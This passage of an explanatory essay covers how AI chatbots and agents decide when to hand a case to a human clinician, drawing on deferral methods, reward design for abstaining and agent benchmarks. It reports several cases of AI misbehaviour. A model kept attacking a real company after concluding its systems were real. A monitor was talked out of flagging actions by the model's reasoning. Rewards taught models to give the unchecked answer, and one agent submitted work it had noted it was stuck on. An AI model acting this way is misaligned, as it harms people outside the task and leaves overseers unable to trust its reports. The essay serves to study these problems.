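The over-escalation figures cover only conversations in which a psychologist had found a real danger, so they don't measure how the chatbot treated people who were safe. The layer wrongly flagged 15% of safe conversations, and nobody rated the replies that followed, which could have ranged from a gentle question to a needless crisis number.

The layer flagged the danger at the same message as the psychologists in 55% of the dangerous conversations, and at a later one in 35%, when a user might already have closed the app. The psychologists rated only a written reply, so although a service could use the same flag to alert a human to join the conversation, that would need its own test.

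### Learning when the human would do better

The safety layer checks only for danger. It doesn't assess whether the available human would handle the case better than the model, which matters when clinicians are busy or make mistakes. Learning to defer is a family of training methods that make this comparison.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the method the form that most later work builds on. The system has a classifier, *h*, which answers, and a rejector, *r*, which decides who answers. For each training case *x*, the developer needs the correct answer, *y*, and the answer a human gave, *m*. The system's loss is its average number of errors:

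*L*(*h*, *r*) = E[ **1**(*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*) · **1**(*r*(*x*) = 0) + **1**(*m* ≠ *y*) · **1**(*r*(*x*) = 1) ]

Here **1** equals one when the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. If the system keeps the case (*r* = 0), only the model's error counts, and if it defers (*r* = 1), only the human's does. The best policy is to defer whenever the human is more likely than the model to be right.

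Training can't easily minimise a count of errors, because a small change in the model usually leaves the count unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag therefore treat "defer" as one more possible answer and minimise

−log *P*(*y*) − **1**(*m* = *y*) log *P*(defer)

where *P* is the probability that the model gives to each option. The first term rewards it for favouring the correct answer. The second rewards it for deferring, but only in cases the human got right.

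Suppose that 70% of a certain kind of message are urgent, and that a clinician judges 90% of them correctly. A fully trained model would give 37% to "urgent", 16% to "not urgent" and 47% to "defer", so it would pass these messages to the clinician. If the clinician were right only 60% of the time, the model would give 44% to "urgent" and 38% to "defer", so it would answer by itself.

The model and the rejector learn together because what the model should learn depends on what the human already does well. Suppose that 60 of every 100 messages are about medication and 40 are about eating. The clinician judges all the medication messages correctly and 70% of the eating messages. The model is too small to learn both kinds well. Trained by itself, it concentrates on the more common kind and reaches 90% on medication and 60% on eating. The clinician is better at both, so the system sends every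 message to the clinician and gets 88 of 100 right. With joint training, the model can leave medication to the clinician and reach 90% on eating. The system then gets 96 right, and the clinician reads 60 messages instead of 100. These numbers are invented, but the paper uses a similar example with two groups.

The advantage should be smaller for a large model that can learn both. The simple loss also treats every error as equally bad, although a missed crisis is far worse than a needless alert. Mozannar and Sontag's more general version lets the developer set a penalty for each error and for asking, which requires weighing misses against needless referrals, as the threshold formula does.

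Most tests of learning to defer have used simulated experts. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used radiologists' actual readings of 324 chest X-rays. The AI was right 92.0% of the time, unaided radiologists 91.9%, and radiologists who saw the AI's opinion 92.3%. A standard deferral system that chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist did no better than the AI alone. When the researchers added a third choice, a radiologist with AI advice, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and the system passed 38% of cases to a human.

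The researchers had to pool the readings of up to ten radiologists into one composite reader, which may be steadier than whoever is on duty. A rejector given only the disease in question, without the image, did as well as any other, apparently because each kind of reader was better at some diseases than at others. A service could begin just as simply, by recording whether the system, the clinician or the two together do best on each kind of problem.

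Such a record would need updating, because people's accuracy changes. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity in reading mammograms fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% later that morning. Their system uses the time and the expert's recent record to decide when to defer. In simulations based on three people who labelled images, it was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than a system that ignored such changes.

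Content moderators face a similar choice between trusting a model and paying for a human review. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) trains a second model to estimate whether a language model's decision is correct, then weighs the cost of an error against the cost of a review. Like Sun and colleagues' method, this leaves the language model unchanged, so it suits a clinic that buys its model from someone else.

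### What the reward for asking teaches

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model generates many responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that received higher rewards. The developer has to decide how much reward to give a response such as "I should ask someone."

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. A model that is right with probability *p* earns 2*p* − 1 on average by answering. If asking earns *a*, answering is better only when *p* is above (1 + *a*)/2. The table applies this to a model whose chance of being right varies by question from 60% to 90%.

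| Reward for asking | Answers only above | What this model learns |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | Never to ask |
| 0 | 50% | Never to ask |
| 0.5 | 75% | To ask about the harder questions |
| 0.9 | 95% | To ask about everything |

Models learn to judge when to abstain only if the reward for abstaining is between 0.2 and 0.8. *TIAR* (2026) points out that a common training scheme sets this reward at zero, which puts the confidence threshold for answering at 50% and so is not neutral. The paper proposes a reward for abstaining that rises as questions get harder for the model.

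The effect of a reward isn't always obvious from its size. In *PACT* (2026), a robot that helps people with tasks earns 1 for acting alone if no question was needed and loses 1 if one was. Asking a question subtracts *c*, but the robot earns 1 if the question was needed. If *c* is 0.2, the robot should ask when the chance that it needs to is above 40%. Even if *c* were 0, the threshold would be 33%, because a robot that asks unnecessarily misses the reward for acting alone. A suicidal crisis might call for a 2% threshold, which, with *c* at 0.2, would require raising the penalty for a missed question from 1 to 58.

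Large penalties for wrong answers create another problem. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied a scheme in which a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −4.5, so a model should answer only when it is more than 82% sure. A model that is right 70% of the time overall would average −0.65 by answering every question and 0 by refusing every question. It should learn to answer only when it is sure enough, but the penalties also weaken its general tendency to answer across all questions. As it answers less often, it has fewer answers to learn from, which leaves little in training that could reverse the trend. The standard safeguard, a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, weakens at the same time.

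Within ten training steps of one experiment, a small language model stopped answering questions it could still solve. The average reward rises towards zero during such a collapse, so a developer who tracks only the average reward sees an improvement. One common way of scaling rewards makes matters worse. Once answers are rare, it has the same effect as reducing the penalty for a wrong answer from 4.5 to 1, which lowers the confidence threshold for answering from 82% to 50%.

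Che and colleagues recommend removing abstention from training. The model always answers and states its confidence, and training rewards both correct answers and accurate confidence. For example, a stated confidence of 70% earns 0.91 if the answer is right and 0.51 if it is wrong, under a rule that gives the highest average reward for honest estimates. The developer applies the threshold for abstaining only when the system is in use. This suits escalation because a service could adjust its threshold for a new kind of user, or for a night with fewer clinicians, without retraining the model. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) instead keeps abstention in the training of search agents and adjusts the reward during training to prevent a collapse.

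Rewards can also favour whichever answer nobody checks. In *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), a model judges whether a short program is correct. Answering "correct" always earns *b*, because nobody checks that answer. Answering "buggy" earns *r*, but only if the model supplies an input that makes the program fail. If a share *p* of its attempts to find such an input succeed, reporting a bug earns more on average when *pr* is greater than *b*. When *pr* was too far below *b*, models learned to answer "correct" nearly every time. When *pr* was three times *b*, two coding models called about half of the correct programs buggy, but they did not do this when it was twice *b*.

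A chatbot's reassurance resembles the unchecked "correct". If a user seems satisfied and leaves, nobody may learn that she was in danger, whereas a clinician examines every escalation and can mark it as needless. A developer who rewards the model on that basis gives it an incentive to reassure people. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments on logic problems, the reward taught a model to report the wrong answer, but the researchers could still read the right one from its internal activity.

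### Agents that can ask a person

Researchers have mostly used coding and data tasks to train and test whether AI systems ask for missing information. In these tasks, researchers can leave out a fact and know which question would recover it. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 programming and database tasks, each altered to leave out several necessary facts. A request might mention "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can question a simulated human, who answers only questions about the missing facts.

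With full information, four leading models of early 2026 completed 75% to 89% of the tasks. When they had to decide what to ask, they completed 4% to 24%. OpenAI's models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more often, but in 45% of one class of failures it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. Many gaps became apparent only after the work had begun. On the database tasks, Opus found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the written request. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would miss most of these gaps, just as an intake interview would have missed the student's vomiting.

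The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B. A useful question added 0.3 to the reward and a useless or repeated one subtracted 0.1, so a question was worth asking if it had at least a 25% chance of being useful. A final reward for the share of gaps found further encouraged asking. After training on 120 tasks, the model asked better questions, found more gaps and completed more work. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that the model had learned something general about noticing what is missing. However, the simulated human was always available and right, and there were only 30 test tasks in each field.

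The choice of question matters as much as the decision to ask. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) rewarded a small model for requesting information that affects the success of a programming task and that users can realistically supply. The model resolved as many unclear requests as GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions. By the same standard, a chatbot should ask the student whether she has fainted rather than what her potassium level is, because she is more likely to know the answer. The method in *CONTRA* (2026) needs no training. It looks for choices that would change what the finished program does and asks the user only about those.

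### Case discussion, borderline cases and follow-up

A reward scores a model's performance but doesn't include the reasons for the score. A supervisor might tell the trainee that the skipped lunch mattered because it was a change from the student's usual habits, and the trainee could then apply the same reasoning to a patient who has stopped sleeping. Clinicians who review an AI system's cases could write down such reasons for the developer to use in training.

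*Act or Escalate?* (2026) offers some evidence that this works. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model on worked examples that estimated the chance of an error, multiplied it by the cost of an error, and compared the result with the cost of escalating. The model then made the right decision every time, except in one case exactly on the boundary, and did equally well on a dataset it had not trained on. The paper attributes this to the written reasoning. But each problem included a signal of how accurate the model's prediction was likely to be, so the model only had to learn to apply the threshold rule. That is much easier than judging from a student's message how likely she is to be in danger.

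Feedback is most useful near the threshold for escalating, where clinicians also disagree most. In the test by Areias and colleagues, when more than one psychologist found danger in a conversation, they agreed on the message where the danger began 61% of the time and differed by more than one turn 25% of the time. How developers settle these disagreements affects what the system learns. The safety layer's alarms about harm to others counted as correct 84% of the time if one psychologist's concern was enough, and 55% of the time if a majority had to share it. If three of five clinicians would call a student today and two would ask her another question first, the training data should keep both views, because a single "escalate" label would teach the model to be more certain than the clinicians were.

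A trainee also learns from what happens after a referral. The eating disorder service might tell her that the student needed treatment and should have been referred a month earlier. An AI system's developer could ask every receiving clinician whether the escalation was necessary and whether it came soon enough. The outcome alone can mislead, because a successful intervention may look like a false alarm. If a clinician calls a suicidal student and she is safe a month later, someone who sees only that outcome could conclude that the call was unnecessary. The clinician's judgement of the danger at the time is therefore a better training label.

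### The cases nobody escalated

A developer who follows up on escalated cases learns little about the users the system didn't escalate, including those it should have. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 users need a human. The system escalates 200 people, and clinicians find that 60 of them needed it. The developer's records then contain 60 correct escalations, 140 needless ones and no misses, although the system missed 40 people. A model retrained on those records would learn to escalate less. It would then miss more people, even though its records would look better.

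The developer can have clinicians read some of the conversations that the system did not escalate, but a random sample easily misses rare failures, as it could with Grow Therapy's coach. If the clinicians have time for 200 conversations, it makes more sense to read mostly those that came close to the threshold. Suppose the system missed 40 cases, and 30 of them are among the 800 conversations closest to the threshold. If the clinicians read one in five of those 800, they will find about six missed cases, and the developer can count each one five times in training to represent the cases they did not read. The remaining 40 readings, spread over 9,000 conversations, will almost certainly miss the other ten cases. The system detected no danger at all in those ten, and the developer will probably hear of them only from families, clinicians or users who come back.

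The system's information about its human experts has the same gap. Mou and colleagues point out that the system learns whether an expert was right only in cases it passed on. If it stops deferring to a tired clinician, it can't detect that she has recovered, so they suggest occasionally deferring to her just to check. A service can do this safely because it only adds human attention, but it could not ethically withhold help from people at random to see who came to harm.

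Researchers who plant the gaps or have psychologists read every conversation avoid the problem, since they know the right answer in each case. Their data are useful for a first round of training. But researchers can plant only the gaps they think of, and they can't learn from simulated conversations which real users would have been better off with a human.

### Where a model is unlike a trainee

A trainee who overlooks eating disorders puts her own patients at risk, but a model with the same weakness can make the same mistake on the same day in every clinic that uses it. In one of the incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs. In each run it eventually concluded in its reasoning that the company's systems were real, yet it did not stop, whereas four trainees would probably have varied more in how they responded.

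A second copy of the model is a poor substitute for a colleague if it reads the same conversation in the same way. Anthropic's fresh copies of Mythos 5 did much better because they saw each piece of evidence without the earlier reasoning about it. A service could similarly show a fresh copy only the user's messages and ask it whether a person should be involved. One advantage of identical copies is that a correction reaches all of them at once, whereas a supervisor has to teach each new trainee separately.

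Clinical supervision assumes that the supervisor knows more than the trainee. But a reviewer may know less than an AI system about a rare drug interaction, or lack the time to follow its reasoning, and a fluent explanation can then persuade the reviewer too easily. Anthropic tested whether one of its automated monitors would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged about half of the model's actions when it couldn't see the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning convinced it that everything was simulated. The monitor was an AI system, but a human reviewer could also reasonably look at what a system did before reading why. Even a less knowledgeable reviewer can check whether the system stayed within its limits and whether it called anyone.

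Trainees can fail a placement and therapists can lose their licence, which discourages recklessness but also leads trainees to hide their mistakes. A model has no career to protect. The nearest equivalent is the reward in training, which the developer can set so that the model isn't penalized for admitting a problem, as Anthropic did with its exit command. But no later punishment can deter the model, so any consequences for failing to escalate have to fall on the company that trained or deployed it.

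That company may also lose money when its system escalates well. Private therapists also earn more by keeping patients, but under their professional codes they should end treatment that no longer helps. A chatbot's developer may want users to return every day, and a model trained on ratings or time spent could learn to keep people talking even if nobody intended it. Suppose a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless referral, so the system should escalate when the chance of danger is above about 2%. If the company implicitly counts losing a user as twice as bad as the needless referral itself, the total harm it assigns to a needless referral triples, and the threshold rises to 5.7%. The chatbot would then not escalate for a student with a 4% chance of being in danger. The company can reduce this risk by having clinicians set the reward for escalating and by keeping user retention figures away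 from the people who train the model.
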